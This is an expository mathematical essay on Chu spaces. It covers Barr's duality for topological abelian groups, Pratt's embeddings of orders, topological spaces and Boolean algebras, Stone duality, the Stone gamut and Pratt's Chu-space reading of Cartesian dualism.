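The theorem almost gives a star-autonomous structure with T as its dualizing object. In *A closed category of reflexive topological abelian groups*, Barr (1977) starts from the category of locally compact abelian groups and observes that it is equivalent to its own opposite but lacks some limits and colimits. It also lacks an internal hom. The continuous homomorphisms between two locally compact abelian groups form a group, but Barr recalls in his history that he found no systematic way to give that group a suitable locally compact topology.

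The discrete additive group P of polynomials with integer coefficients illustrates the difficulty. A homomorphism from P to ℝ is determined by its values at 1, x, x² and so on, which can be any real numbers, so the homomorphisms form the group ℝ^ℕ of all sequences of real numbers. In the natural topology on ℝ^ℕ, a basic neighbourhood of the zero sequence restricts only finitely many terms. The other terms can be any real numbers, so ℝ^ℕ is not locally compact.

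In the 1970s, Barr solved this by enlarging the category of locally compact abelian groups by hand, essentially completing it inside the category of topological abelian groups. The resulting category was star-autonomous, with T as dualizing object, and had all limits and colimits. But Barr concedes that it was not easy to understand which groups belonged to it.

### Characters in place of a topology

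An object of Chu(Ab, T) is a pair (A, X) of abelian groups with a pairing A ⊗ X → T, where A, X and T carry no topology. Every topological abelian group G gives such a pair, consisting of G without its topology and the group of continuous characters of G. The pair for ℝ is (ℝ, ℝ), and the pair for the circle with its usual topology is (T, ℤ).

Many abelian groups A allow several choices of X. For A = ℤ, X could be all of T, the rational points ℚ/ℤ, or the multiples of √2 modulo 1. Each choice determines which integers count as close to 0. With the rational points, the factorials n! approach 0, because n! · p/q is a whole number once n ≥ q. With the multiples of √2, the integers 12 and 29 are fairly close to 0, because 12√2 ≈ 16.97 and 29√2 ≈ 41.01. With all of T, no sequence of non-zero integers approaches 0.

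The choice of characters also restricts the maps. A homomorphism from ℤ to itself is multiplication by some integer m. If the source has the multiples of √2 as its characters and the target has the rational points, then m/q must be a multiple of √2 modulo 1 for every positive integer q. The only rational point that is such a multiple is 0, so every q must divide m, and the only map is zero. If the source has all of T as its characters, every m gives a map to either of the other two versions.

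Barr reached this idea in 1998 by viewing a topology on a set as a choice of certain functions from the set to a two-point space. For a group, he suggests that it might make more sense to choose homomorphisms to a standard group.

By the general theorem, the dualizing object of Chu(V, ⊥) is (⊥, I). The unit of the tensor product of abelian groups is ℤ, so here the dualizing object is (T, ℤ), the pair that represents the circle with its usual topology. The embedded copy of T instead has all the homomorphisms from T to itself as its states, and most of these are discontinuous. So although V contains only groups without a topology, the states of the dualizing object are exactly the continuous characters of the circle.

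The internal hom from P to ℝ is no longer a problem. As a pair, P has all sequences in T as its characters. By the formula for ⊸, the points of P ⊸ ℝ are the homomorphisms from P to ℝ, which form ℝ^ℕ, and its states are the elements of P ⊗ ℝ, the polynomials with real coefficients. A sequence s pairs with a polynomial r₀ + r₁x + … + rₙxⁿ to give r₀s₀ + … + rₙsₙ modulo 1.

### Non-singular pairs and the corrected tensor

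Some pairs cannot come from a topological group. For example, (0, ℤ) cannot, because the trivial group has only one character. As with vector spaces, a pair (A, X) is separated if only 0 in A pairs to zero with all of X, and extensional if only 0 in X pairs to zero with all of A. A pair is non-singular if it is both, and the non-singular pairs form the full subcategory chu(Ab, T), written with a small c. In a non-singular pair, X is a group of characters of A that separates the elements of A. A map from (A, X) to another non-singular pair (B, Y) is a homomorphism f from A to B such that composing f with any character in Y gives a character in X.

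The dual of a non-singular pair is non-singular, but the tensor product of two non-singular pairs may not be. Barr (1999), in *Separability of tensor in Chu categories of vector spaces*, gives an example with the pair (ℚ, ℤ), where ⟨q, n⟩ is nq times a fixed irrational number, modulo 1. We again take √2 as that number. The pair is non-singular because nq√2 is irrational unless n or q is 0. The points of (ℚ, ℤ) ⊗ (ℚ, ℤ) are ℚ ⊗ ℚ ≅ ℚ, and its states are the maps from (ℚ, ℤ) to its dual (ℤ, ℚ). Such a map consists of two homomorphisms from ℚ to ℤ. Both must be zero, since the image of a rational number is divisible by every positive integer, and 0 is the only such integer. The tensor product is therefore (ℚ, 0), which is singular because its only state pairs to 0 with every point.

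Only separation can fail in this way. A state of (A, X) ⊗ (B, Y) consists of homomorphisms g from A to Y and g′ from B to X. If the state pairs to zero with every a ⊗ b, then each character g(a) is zero on B, so g(a) = 0 because (B, Y) is extensional. Hence g = 0, and likewise g′ = 0. So the tensor product of extensional pairs is extensional, and by duality the internal hom from an extensional pair to a separated pair is separated.

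The adjustment is to divide out what the pairing cannot detect:

(A, X) ⊗ (B, Y) = ((A ⊗ B)/N, [(A, X), (Y, B)])

(A, X) ⊸ (B, Y) = ([(A, X), (B, Y)], (A ⊗ Y)/M)

Here N contains the elements of A ⊗ B that pair to zero with every state, and M contains the elements of A ⊗ Y that pair to zero with every map from (A, X) to (B, Y). (One sentence in Barr's 2017 article exchanges the two corrections.)

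The adjusted operations still satisfy Hom(A ⊗ B, C) ≅ Hom(B, A ⊸ C). Let (f, f′) be any map from a pair (A, X) to a separated pair (B, Y). If a pairs to zero with all of X, then ⟨f(a), y⟩ = ⟨a, f′(y)⟩ = 0 for every y, so f(a) = 0 because (B, Y) is separated. Dividing out the undetectable points of a tensor product therefore does not change the maps from it to a non-singular pair. By duality, the correction to the internal hom does not change the maps into it from a non-singular pair. The isomorphism therefore carries over from the original operations. Barr proved the general version in 1998, for any closed category with pullbacks and a suitable notion of one-to-one arrow, and concluded that the non-singular pairs form a star-autonomous category.

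Vector spaces, Mackey's original case, need no correction. Any element of V ⊗ W lies in V₀ ⊗ W₀ for some finite-dimensional subspaces V₀ and W₀. Barr shows that when the pairs are non-singular, V₀ and W₀, each paired with all its functionals, split off as direct summands, so a state on V₀ ⊗ W₀ that is nonzero on the element extends to V ⊗ W. Subgroups such as ℤ in ℚ are not direct summands.

The corrected tensor product can be much smaller than the algebraic one. In Ab, T ⊗ T is a rational vector space with as many dimensions as there are real numbers. But there is no non-zero homomorphism from T to ℤ, so the tensor product of the pair (T, ℤ) with itself has no non-zero state, and the correction reduces it to 0. Barr, in *On duality of topological abelian groups*, finds this unsurprising, since ℚ/ℤ is dense in the circle and ℚ/ℤ ⊗ ℚ/ℤ is already 0 in Ab. For any a and b in ℚ/ℤ, there is an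 n > 0 with nb = 0 and an a′ with na′ = a, so a ⊗ b = na′ ⊗ b = a′ ⊗ nb = 0.

Restricting to non-singular pairs has another drawback. In an abelian category, kernels and quotients behave as they do for abelian groups, and in particular any map that is both monic and epic (the categorical version of onto) is an isomorphism. Barr (1998) pointed out in *Chu(Ab,circle) is abelian*, part of a mailing-list exchange with Pratt, that the full category of pairs is abelian but chu(Ab, T) is not. For example, the identity map from the discrete line to the usual line is one-to-one on points, and the map it induces from characters of the usual line to characters of the discrete line is also one-to-one. It is therefore monic and epic among non-singular pairs, but it is not an isomorphism, because the discrete line has many more characters. In the larger category it is not even monic, because a monic map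 there must be onto on states.

### The weakest and the strongest topology

To return from pairs to topological groups, let (A, X) be a non-singular pair. The weak topology on A is the coarsest one in which every character in X is continuous. A neighbourhood of 0 contains all the elements at which some finite list of characters in X take values close to 0. Equivalently, we embed A in T^X, a product of circles, by sending each a to the family of values ⟨a, x⟩ for x in X, and give A the subspace topology.

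This topology makes no character outside X continuous. If χ is a continuous character, then there are x₁, …, xₙ in X such that χ(a) lies within ¼ of 0 whenever every ⟨a, xᵢ⟩ is close enough to 0. The elements a with ⟨a, xᵢ⟩ = 0 for every i form a subgroup, so χ maps them onto a subgroup of T that lies within ¼ of 0. The only such subgroup is {0}, since repeatedly doubling a non-zero point eventually takes it more than ¼ away from 0. So χ(a) depends only on the n values ⟨a, xᵢ⟩. Because T is compact, χ extends continuously to the closure of the set of these n-tuples in Tⁿ, and then, by Pontryagin duality, to a character of Tⁿ. The characters of Tⁿ are the combinations k₁t₁ + … + kₙtₙ with integer coefficients. Hence χ = k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ, which belongs to X because X is a group.

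Other topologies on A can have the same characters. For example, if we take all of T as the characters of ℤ, the discrete topology has the same characters as the weak topology but is different from it. To see the difference, take any finite list of characters θ₁, …, θₖ. Among the points (nθ₁, …, nθₖ) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, there are two as close together as we like. Subtracting one value of n from the other gives a non-zero integer that every character in the list sends close to 0, so 0 is not isolated in the weak topology.

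Barr considers the topological groups that are subgroups of products of locally compact groups. Among such topologies on A with character group X, there is also a finest one, called the strong or Mackey topology after its counterpart for vector spaces. We get it by mapping A diagonally into the product of copies of A, one for each of these topologies. The hard part is again to show that no new character becomes continuous, and the proof reduces a character on an infinite product to finitely many factors. It also requires every continuous character on a subgroup to extend to the whole group. Barr and Kleisli (2001), in *On Mackey topologies in topological abelian groups*, showed that this condition is necessary. If we replace the locally compact groups with another class, the finest topologies exist for all the resulting groups exactly when continuous characters extend from subgroups of groups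 in that class.

Barr's equivalence theorem states that chu(Ab, T) is equivalent to each of two full subcategories of the category of topological abelian groups: the groups with the weak topology and the groups with the strong topology. Both subcategories are therefore star-autonomous. The weak category consists of the topological subgroups of compact groups, so it excludes discrete ℤ. The strong category contains all locally compact groups. This follows from a 1962 theorem of Irving Glicksberg, which states that a homomorphism between locally compact groups is continuous if its composites with continuous characters are. The dual of a locally compact group in the strong category is its Pontryagin dual with its usual topology.

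The internal hom that Barr missed in 1975 thus exists in the strong category. Its elements are the continuous homomorphisms from G to H, and it has the strongest topology whose characters are the sums of maps f ↦ χ(f(x)), with x in G and χ a character of H. Evaluation, which takes a character and an element to a point of T, is continuous in each argument separately, but Barr presumes that it is not jointly continuous in general.

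Which topology is strongest depends on the groups we allow at the start. If we allow only subgroups of compact groups, the strong and weak topologies coincide. If we allow subgroups of products of compact and discrete groups, the class still does not include the real line.

In the 2017 article, Barr warns that there is "less there than meets the eye" in this extension of Pontryagin duality. Locally compact groups have a Haar measure, a notion of size that translation does not change, which makes it possible to take the dual of functions as well as homomorphisms. Fourier series and Fourier integrals come from this. Objects in the larger category do not have such a measure in general.

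### Is it the category Barr built by hand?

In his 2006 history, Barr asked whether the star-autonomous category of topological groups that comes from chu(Ab, T) is the one he had constructed by hand. He wrote that he did not know, had no idea how to approach the question, and saw no need for the answer.

His own 1998 article contains much of what is needed. There he describes the groups of the 1979 monograph by three conditions. Any continuous homomorphism from a dense subgroup of a compact group to such a group must extend to the whole compact group, its dual must have the same property, and the group must be isomorphic to its double dual. He proves that these groups form a star-autonomous subcategory of the strong groups, and he calls the categories of the new approach "larger".

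One of the three versions of ℤ, whose characters are the multiples of √2, shows that the strong category is larger than the hand-built one. Its weak topology is that of a dense subgroup of the circle, with n at the point n√2. This is the only topology with these characters of the kind that Barr considers. In a locally compact group, the multiples of a single element either have a compact closure or form an infinite discrete group. An infinite discrete copy would make every character of ℤ continuous, so only compact closures can occur, and ℤ is a subgroup of a product of compact groups. Its strong topology is therefore the weak one. The identity map on this group does not extend to a continuous homomorphism from the circle to the group, because the extension would fix every point of a dense subgroup and hence every point of the circle, but the group is countable and the circle is not. So the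 group violates the extension condition, and the hand-built category does not contain it. This argument compares the two as categories of topological groups, and does not exclude an equivalence that matches the groups in some other way.

The 2017 article does not return to this question, but it proves the equivalence theorem for groups and vector spaces with a single argument. The main requirements are that the value object is complete and has a neighbourhood of 0 containing no non-zero subobject, that maps into it separate points, and that such maps extend from subobjects. The continuous maps from the value object to itself must also reduce to the unit I. André Joyal had asked whether Mackey's theory holds over the p-adic numbers, the completion of the rationals under a distance based on divisibility by a prime p. The theorem shows that it holds over these and every other locally compact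 field.

Barr also shows that the topology of the field makes no difference for vector spaces, since the real numbers with the discrete topology lead to an equivalent category. The same substitution does not appear to work for the circle. The continuous homomorphisms from the circle to itself form a copy of ℤ, but with the discrete topology there are 2ᶜ homomorphisms, where c is the cardinality of the real numbers. Composition of these homomorphisms is not commutative.

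## Sets and two values: topological spaces, orders and Stone duality

In Chu(Ab, T) the points already form a group, and the choice of characters adds something like a topology. If V is the category of sets and K = {0, 1}, the points are only a set, so any further structure must come from the choice of columns. Chu(Set, {0, 1}) still contains copies of the categories of ordered sets, topological spaces, complete semilattices and Boolean algebras.

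### Which columns are present

Take two points, a and b. A column assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are four possible columns, which we write as 00, 01, 10 and 11 with the entry for a first. The embedding i of the general theorem sends the set {a, b} to the matrix that has all four. To represent the chain a ≤ b, we keep only the columns whose 1s form an upper set, meaning a set that contains everything above each of its members. The set {a} is not an upper set, because b lies above a, so the column 10 drops out and three remain:

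| | ∅ | {b} | {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A function f from the points of one such matrix to the points of another is half of a Chu morphism if every column of the target, read off at the points f(x), is a column of the source. In terms of subsets, whenever a target column marks a subset v, some source column must mark the preimage f⁻¹(v), the set of points that f sends into v.

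Of the four functions from the chain to itself, only the exchange of a and b fails, because it turns 01 into the missing column 10. The three that pass, the identity and the two constant functions, are exactly the functions that preserve the order. All four functions from the set {a, b} to the chain pass, since the set has every possible column. Of the four functions from the chain to the set, only the two constant ones pass. In general, f must not produce a column that is missing from the source, and it doesn't need to be checked against a column that is missing from the target.

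Other selections of columns turn the same two points into other structures:

| Columns | Structure on a and b | Functions to itself that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | set | all four |
| 00, 01, 11 | chain a ≤ b | identity, both constants |
| 01, 11 | complete inf-semilattice with a < b | identity, constant b |
| 00, 01 | vector space over the two-element field, with a as zero | identity, constant a |
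| 01, 10 | the swap matrix | identity, exchange |
| 01 | Boolean algebra with a as 0 and b as 1 | identity |

Each line except the swap matrix, which has no traditional name, describes a familiar structure, and the functions that pass are the ones that preserve it. The same matrix can represent objects of different categories. For example, the matrix with columns 00 and 01 also represents the two-element order in the category whose maps preserve sups.

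A topological space is a set with a family of subsets, its open sets, that contains all unions and all finite intersections of its members. A function between spaces is continuous if the preimage of every open set is open. If a space's matrix has one column for each open set, this condition is the test above, so the Chu morphisms between such matrices are exactly the continuous maps. De Paiva and Pratt credit this embedding to a 1991 paper by Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher, who called the matrices games and read the entries as payoffs.

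A Chu space need not satisfy the conditions on unions and intersections, so *Universal topology* (Pratt, 1998) presents Chu spaces as generalized topological spaces. The swap matrix violates these conditions because it lacks the columns 00 and 11, which are the only possible preimages under a constant function.

Topologies are also more expressive than orders. The upper sets of an order always form a topology. Conversely, a topology determines an order (possibly with ties) in which x ≤ y if every open set that contains x also contains y. But different topologies can determine the same order, as an example in *Chu Spaces* shows. Take the numbers 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 2 ≤ … with an element ∞ above them all. The non-empty upper sets are {∞} and the sets {n, n + 1, …, ∞}. If we remove {∞}, the rest still form a topology, because only an infinite intersection of them produces {∞}. The order stays the same,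 but the function to the chain a ≤ b that sends every number to a and ∞ to b is no longer continuous, since the preimage of {b} is {∞}. A continuous function that sends all the numbers to a must now send ∞ to a too, as if ∞ were their limit.

### Why the embeddings are full

nLab derives these embeddings from a single recipe. Let C be a category whose objects are sets with some structure and whose arrows are the functions that respect it. Choose an object **2** of C whose elements are 0 and 1. The recipe sends an object c to the matrix whose points are the elements of c and whose states are the arrows φ from c to **2**, with φ(x) as the entry at x and φ.

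For ordered sets, **2** is the chain 0 ≤ 1, because each order-preserving function to this chain determines the upper set that it sends to 1. For topological spaces, **2** is the Sierpiński space, whose open sets are ∅, {1} and {0, 1}. Each continuous function to this space determines the open set that it sends to 1.

Let f be a function from the elements of c to the elements of d. It is half of a Chu morphism exactly when φ ∘ f is an arrow of C for every arrow φ from d to **2**. The other half must then send φ to φ ∘ f, since no two columns are equal. Every arrow f of C meets this condition, because a composite of arrows is an arrow. So the recipe gives a functor that sends distinct arrows to distinct Chu morphisms. For this functor to be a full embedding, f must also be an arrow whenever all the composites φ ∘ f are. This depends on whether d has enough arrows to **2** to determine its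 structure.

For ordered sets, the converse has a short proof. Suppose that f⁻¹(v) is an upper set of c for every upper set v of d, and let p ≤ q in c. Let v be the set of all y in d with f(p) ≤ y. This is an upper set containing f(p), so p belongs to f⁻¹(v). Since f⁻¹(v) is an upper set and p ≤ q, it also contains q. Hence f(q) is in v, so f(p) ≤ f(q), and f preserves the order.

If the structure consists of operations, another argument covers many cases at once. Take Boolean algebras, whose operations ∧, ∨ and ¬ obey the laws of "and", "or" and "not", as intersection, union and complement do for the subsets of a set. Suppose that φ ∘ f is a homomorphism for every homomorphism φ from d to {0, 1}. Then

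φ(f(x ∨ y)) = φ(f(x)) ∨ φ(f(y)) = φ(f(x) ∨ f(y)).

The first step holds because φ ∘ f is a homomorphism, and the second because φ is. If the homomorphisms to {0, 1} separate the elements of d, then f(x ∨ y) = f(x) ∨ f(y), and the same argument works for the other operations. It also works if we replace ∨ by addition in a vector space over the two-element field, or by an arbitrary inf in a complete inf-semilattice.

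We still need to check that the arrows to **2** tell elements apart. In a complete inf-semilattice, if x is not below y, the function that is 1 on everything above x and 0 elsewhere separates them. For vector spaces we need a basis, and for Boolean algebras we need the ultrafilter theorem, by which each non-zero element has a homomorphism to {0, 1} that sends it to 1. In general, both require a form of the axiom of choice.

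The columns in the matrix of a complete inf-semilattice correspond to its elements, so a Chu morphism consists of an inf-preserving function and its left adjoint. In Barr's example, the left adjoint is the function's dual.

The recipe fails for groups if **2** is the group with two elements. The only homomorphism from the cyclic group ℤ/3 to it is the zero map, so the matrix of ℤ/3 has three points and a single column of zeros. All 27 functions from ℤ/3 to itself pass the test, but only three are homomorphisms. Pratt's embedding of groups uses eight values instead of two.

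### Transposing the matrix

The matrix of the set {a, b} has two points and four states. Its transpose has four points, which are the subsets ∅, {a}, {b} and {a, b}, and two states:

| | contains a | contains b |
|---|---|---|
| **∅** | 0 | 0 |
| **{a}** | 1 | 0 |
| **{b}** | 0 | 1 |
| **{a, b}** | 1 | 1 |

These four subsets form a Boolean algebra. The two columns are its only homomorphisms to {0, 1}, because a homomorphism must send ∅ to 0, {a, b} to 1, and the complements {a} and {b} to different values. So the transpose is the matrix that the recipe assigns to the four-element Boolean algebra, and the transposed morphisms are the homomorphisms from this algebra to itself. For example, the function that sends both a and b to a becomes the homomorphism that sends each subset to its preimage, so {a} goes to {a, b} and {b} goes to ∅.

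The transpose of the chain's matrix has three points, ∅, {b} and {a, b}, each contained in the next. It represents a distributive lattice, which has ∧, ∨, 0 and 1 but need not have ¬. Its two columns are the homomorphisms from the lattice to {0, 1}, one sending the middle element to 0 and the other sending it to 1. The three order-preserving functions from the chain to itself become the three homomorphisms from the lattice to itself, which send the middle element to the bottom, the middle or the top.

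The choice of columns matters more for infinite sets. The transpose of the matrix of a set X has the subsets of X as points and one column for each element x, which marks the subsets that contain x. These columns preserve infinite unions and intersections, and the matrix represents a complete atomic Boolean algebra (CABA). A CABA is a Boolean algebra isomorphic to the algebra of all subsets of some set, and its homomorphisms preserve infinite operations as well as finite ones. If X is infinite, other functions to {0, 1} preserve only the finite operations, such as those that send every finite subset to 0 and X to 1. Adding a column for each of these functions gives the matrix of the same algebra as a plain Boolean algebra.

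The duals of plain Boolean algebras are Stone spaces, which are compact spaces where any two distinct points can be separated by a clopen set, meaning one that is both open and closed. We now take **2** to be the two-point space in which every subset is open, so a column marks a clopen set instead of an arbitrary open one. The clopen sets of a Stone space generate its topology, so a function that passes the test is continuous.

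For example, let B be the Boolean algebra of the finite sets of whole numbers and their complements. Its homomorphisms to {0, 1} are "contains n", for each n, and "is infinite". In the transpose these homomorphisms become points, which we can label 0, 1, 2, … and ∞. The columns correspond to the finite sets without ∞ and their complements. In this space, unlike the ordered one with the same points, every finite set without ∞ is clopen, and the sequence 0, 1, 2, … converges only to ∞.

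Marshall Stone's theorem states that the category of Stone spaces is equivalent to the opposite of the category of Boolean algebras. Transposition reverses the arrows, so to prove the theorem we need only show that transposition turns the matrices of Boolean algebras into those of Stone spaces, and vice versa.

Let B be a Boolean algebra. Each element b gives the set V_b of homomorphisms that send b to 1. The slides *a hint of Chu* (2020) take these sets as a basis for the topology and use ultrafilters as the points, where an ultrafilter is the set of elements that a homomorphism sends to 1. This space is compact, and by the ultrafilter theorem different elements give different sets V_b. These are the only clopen sets, because any clopen set is a union of sets V_b, which compactness reduces to a finite union. Since V_b ∪ V_c = V_{b∨c}, this finite union is itself one of the sets V_b.

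Now let ψ be a homomorphism from the algebra of clopen sets of a Stone space to {0, 1}. Any finitely many clopen sets that ψ sends to 1 have a common point, because ψ also sends their intersection to 1 and sends ∅ to 0. By compactness, all the clopen sets that ψ sends to 1 have a common point x. If ψ sends a clopen set to 0, it sends the complement to 1, so x is not in that set. Therefore ψ sends a clopen set to 1 exactly when the set contains x, and the columns of the transpose are all the homomorphisms.

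The same analysis applies to the relatives of Stone duality. In the nLab account, the two-element set carries two structures, one for each side of the duality, and the arrows from an object c to **2** become the elements of its dual. The transpose of the matrix of c is the matrix of the dual if every arrow from the dual to **2** is evaluation at an element of c. *Contextuality in logical form* (Abramsky and Barbosa, 2022) lists several such pairs, including finite sets with finite Boolean algebras and all sets with CABAs. It also lists commutative C*-algebras with locally compact Hausdorff spaces, but that duality relies on complex-valued functions. According to nLab's *Stone duality*, distributive lattices are dual to Priestley spaces, which are Stone spaces with a compatible order. Complete semilattices and finite-dimensional vector spaces over the two-element field have duals of their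 own kind, so transposing their matrices gives matrices of the same kind.

### Points forwards, states backwards

Pratt treats the points and states of a Chu space as equally basic, whereas in topology and algebra one usually starts with the points and defines open sets or functionals on them. The structure of a Chu space consists in which states it permits.

A morphism maps states backwards, but we can also follow them from source to target. A source state may then have several target states that map to it, or none. So a morphism can merge points and add new ones, while it can copy states and delete them. The identity function on {a, b}, as a morphism from the set to the chain, deletes the state 10, which imposes the order. Sending c to a, as a morphism from a one-point set {c} to the set {a, b}, copies states. The state with value 1 at c becomes both 10 and 11, because the new point b can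 have either value.

On his web page, Pratt uses text editing as an example of a morphism. The points are all strings of three letters, the states are the positions 1, 2 and 3, and each entry is the letter at that position. Deleting the first letter sends each string to a two-letter string. The other half of the morphism sends each position in the new string to the position its letter came from in the old one, so 1 goes to 2 and 2 goes to 3. If the edit instead doubles the first letter, positions 1 and 2 of the new string both go to position 1 of the old one. If the alphabet is {0, 1}, the matrix of three-letter strings is the transpose of the matrix of a three-element set, so these operations are homomorphisms of finite Boolean algebras.

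In these years Pratt worked mainly on concurrent computation, in which several processes run at once. There the points are events, the states are the possible situations during a run, and an entry is 1 if the event has happened in that state. The matrix of the set {a, b} then represents two independent events, which can happen in either order. In the matrix of a ≤ b, every state with a 1 at a also has a 1 at b, so event b comes first. The swap matrix represents a choice of one event or the other.

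His standard example of a tensor product is a railway timetable. Trains t₁ and t₂ run in that order, and stations s₁ and s₂ lie along the line in that order. Each pair has the states 00, 10 and 11, with the earlier member's digit first. The points of the tensor product are the four events "train t stops at station s". By the general formula, a state is a two-by-two table of zeros and ones in which each row is a state of the stations and each column is a state of the trains. Nine tables have permitted rows, and six of these also have permitted columns. These six states require t₁ to stop at s₁ first and t₂ to stop at s₂ last, but allow the other two stops in either order. A conductor on either train would see it stop at s₁ and then s₂, and a stationmaster at either station would see t₁ stop and then t₂.

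In a mailing-list exchange with Pratt, Steve Vickers objected that requiring the points of a space to form a set destroys too much topological structure. He was willing to take "set" to mean an object of any topos, a category enough like the category of sets to replace it, but argued that even then the points side would sometimes contain nothing useful. He preferred generalized points, which are maps into the space from other spaces as well as from the one-point space.

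### The Stone gamut

*The Stone Gamut* (Pratt, 1995) arranges mathematical structures in a plane. The vertical coordinate, complexity, depends on the number of values in K. With no values, a matrix cannot have both points and states, which leaves only sets, CABAs and the empty matrix. With one value, every entry is the same, so the objects of Chu(Set, 1) are just pairs of sets. Orders, lattices and the other structures of Stone duality appear when K has two values.

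The horizontal coordinate, coherence, runs from −1 for sets to 1 for CABAs and depends on the shape of the matrix. Consider a finite matrix over {0, 1} with r different rows and s different columns. There are 2ʳ possible columns on r points, so P = 2ʳ − s of them are missing, and likewise Q = 2ˢ − r possible rows are missing. The coordinate is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

A set has every column, so P = 0 and the coordinate is −1. For the transpose of a set Q = 0 and the coordinate is 1. Transposing any matrix exchanges P and Q and so changes the sign. (The signs vary between sources. The table in nLab's *Stone gamut* places sets at 1.)

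The table below gives the values for the matrices above. Its last column compares the morphisms from each matrix to itself with all the functions on its points.

| Matrix | Points | States | P | Q | Coordinate | Maps to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-element set | 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 | −1 | 4 of 4 |
| chain a ≤ b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | −5/7 | 3 of 4 |
| swap matrix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
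| three-element distributive lattice | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/7 | 3 of 27 |
| four-element Boolean algebra | 4 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 256 |

Pratt describes the horizontal axis as a scale of stiffness. He compares sets to sand and vector spaces to a block of rubber, and Boolean algebras are the stiffest. The last column of the table illustrates this. A function on a set can move each element independently, but a homomorphism on the four-element Boolean algebra is determined by where it sends {a}.

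Pratt describes orders as ranging from the stiffness of sets to that of vector spaces, and distributive lattices from there to Boolean algebras. Finite orders never reach 0, the coordinate of a finite vector space over the two-element field. An order with r elements has at least r + 1 upper sets, so it has more states than points. Whenever this happens, Q is more than 2P and the coordinate is below −1/3. A chain of ten elements has P = 1,013 and Q = 2,038, so its coordinate is about −0.336. By symmetry, matrices with more points than states lie above 1/3, so 0 is the only value that occurs between −1/3 and 1/3. Pratt noticed this gap and called it odd.

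The exact numbers are partly a matter of convention. nLab uses the name discreteness for any function that takes values between −1 and 1, depends only on the numbers of different rows and columns, and changes sign under transposition. Pratt's is one such function. In another 1995 paper he considers a formula based on the ratio of these two numbers, which would fill the interval more evenly, but remarks that one would first need a reason to want this. The formula also does not apply to infinite matrices, and it gives 0 for every square matrix, including the swap matrix and the two-element semilattice, which have different maps.

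### Descartes's two substances

That other paper applies Chu spaces to philosophy. René Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact in the pineal gland. His critics objected that things so unlike each other could not interact in any ordinary sense. Malebranche attributed each apparent interaction to God's intervention, while Leibniz supposed that mind and body stay synchronized without interacting. Many later philosophers gave up dualism and kept only mind or only matter.

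Pratt (1995), in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics*, proposes that a Chu space can supply the missing interaction. Its points are the events of a body and its states are the states of a mind. Physically, an entry of 1 means that the event makes an impression on the state, forwards in time. Mentally, it means that the state infers, backwards in time, that the event has happened. Pratt's example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", where the state is the thinker's and the event is the thinker's existence. Since the inference concerns an earlier event, he suggests that the conclusion should be "I was".

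In this picture there is no direct interaction between two events or between two states. The relations within each side come from the matrix by an operation called residuation:

- Event a precedes event b if every state with a 1 at b also has a 1 at a.
- A transition from state x to state y is possible if every event with a 1 in x also has a 1 in y.

In the matrix of the chain a ≤ b, event b precedes event a, and the transitions lead from 00 to 01 to 11. In the matrices of the two-element set and the swap, neither event precedes the other. The two-element set has two routes from 00 to 11, while the swap matrix has no transition between its two states. Descartes's followers took interaction within mind and within body for granted and could not explain interaction between them. Pratt reverses this order, taking interaction between mind and body as basic and deriving the other two kinds from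 it.

The derivation is a mathematical argument, since residuation turns any relation between events and states into an order on the events and another on the states, both possibly with ties. But precedence is weaker than causation, because two events with equal rows precede each other even if neither causes the other. The matrix also doesn't explain how its entries come about, which is what Descartes's critics had asked. Pratt takes the relation between events and states as given and interprets it as causal interaction without proving that it is.

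He does argue for calling points physical and states mental. He regards sets as pure bodies and transposed sets as pure minds. His first argument is that mathematicians merge and add elements when they work with spaces and groups, whereas logicians and computer scientists copy and delete them when they work with proofs and spreadsheets. This appeals to the habits of the two professions and assumes that spaces and groups are physical.

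The second argument compares the operations on each side. A set has no operations, while a CABA has as many as its homomorphisms allow, since every function from 2ˣ to {0, 1}, for any set X of arguments, gives an operation that they preserve. This difference is a mathematical fact, but the step from "has no operations" to "is physical" is an analogy. Pratt nevertheless writes that he has established which side is physical.

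He presents another comparison explicitly as an analogy. Negation exchanges the numbers −1 and 1, and the interval between them joins them. Likewise, transposition exchanges sets and transposed sets, and the other Chu spaces lie between the two. The horizontal coordinate of the Stone gamut quantifies this comparison, but it measures only how far the matrix is from having every column or every row, and is not evidence about how much of a thing is mental.

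In the text-editing example, Pratt uses the direction of time to decide what is physical and what is mental. He counts the positions as physical and the strings as mental, because a string is a state of the text. Deleting or copying a letter carries strings forwards in time and traces positions backwards, so he classes it as a mental operation. Adding an empty position at the end is physical, because it carries the old positions forwards but gives no function from the old strings to the new ones, as nothing determines the new letter. Transposition alone would not settle which side to call mental, since it swaps the two sides and reverses the arrows.

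On his web page, Pratt connects the philosophers who kept only one substance with the two ways of breaking the symmetry of a matrix. He credits Hume with taking the points as basic and defining states as functions from points to K, and Berkeley with doing the reverse. In the paper he claims that no other theory has satisfactorily explained the interaction as Descartes conceived it, but he concedes that it is a good question whether a theory with one substance would serve just as well. His case for dualism therefore rests largely on the uses of Chu spaces in concurrent computation, in logic and, with complex numbers as values, in quantum mechanics.

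## Sets and larger value sets: Pratt's universality theorems and quantum systems

Over {0, 1}, the matrix of the group ℤ/3 has one column of zeros, and all 27 functions from the group to itself pass the test. A third value repairs this. Let K = {0, 1, 2} and take the three homomorphisms from ℤ/3 to itself as the columns:

| | x ↦ 0 | x ↦ x | x ↦ 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
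| **2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Reading the middle column at the points f(x) gives f itself, so a function f can be a map only if it is one of the three columns. All three columns are maps, so the maps are exactly the homomorphisms. K is still only a set of symbols, and the addition of ℤ/3 enters through the choice of columns.

### Vector spaces

ℤ/3 is also the one-dimensional vector space over the field with three elements. For a vector space over any field, we can take the vectors as points, the linear functionals as states and the field's elements as K. Lafont and Streicher (1991) use vocabulary that fits this example in *Games semantics for linear logic*, where a game consists of vectors, forms and an evaluation bracket. They also call the vectors strategies and the forms co-strategies. They wanted an interpretation of linear logic that covered finite-dimensional vector spaces, topological spaces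 and the coherence spaces that Girard had used for his logic. De Paiva and Pratt call the paper the first to relate linear logic to games.

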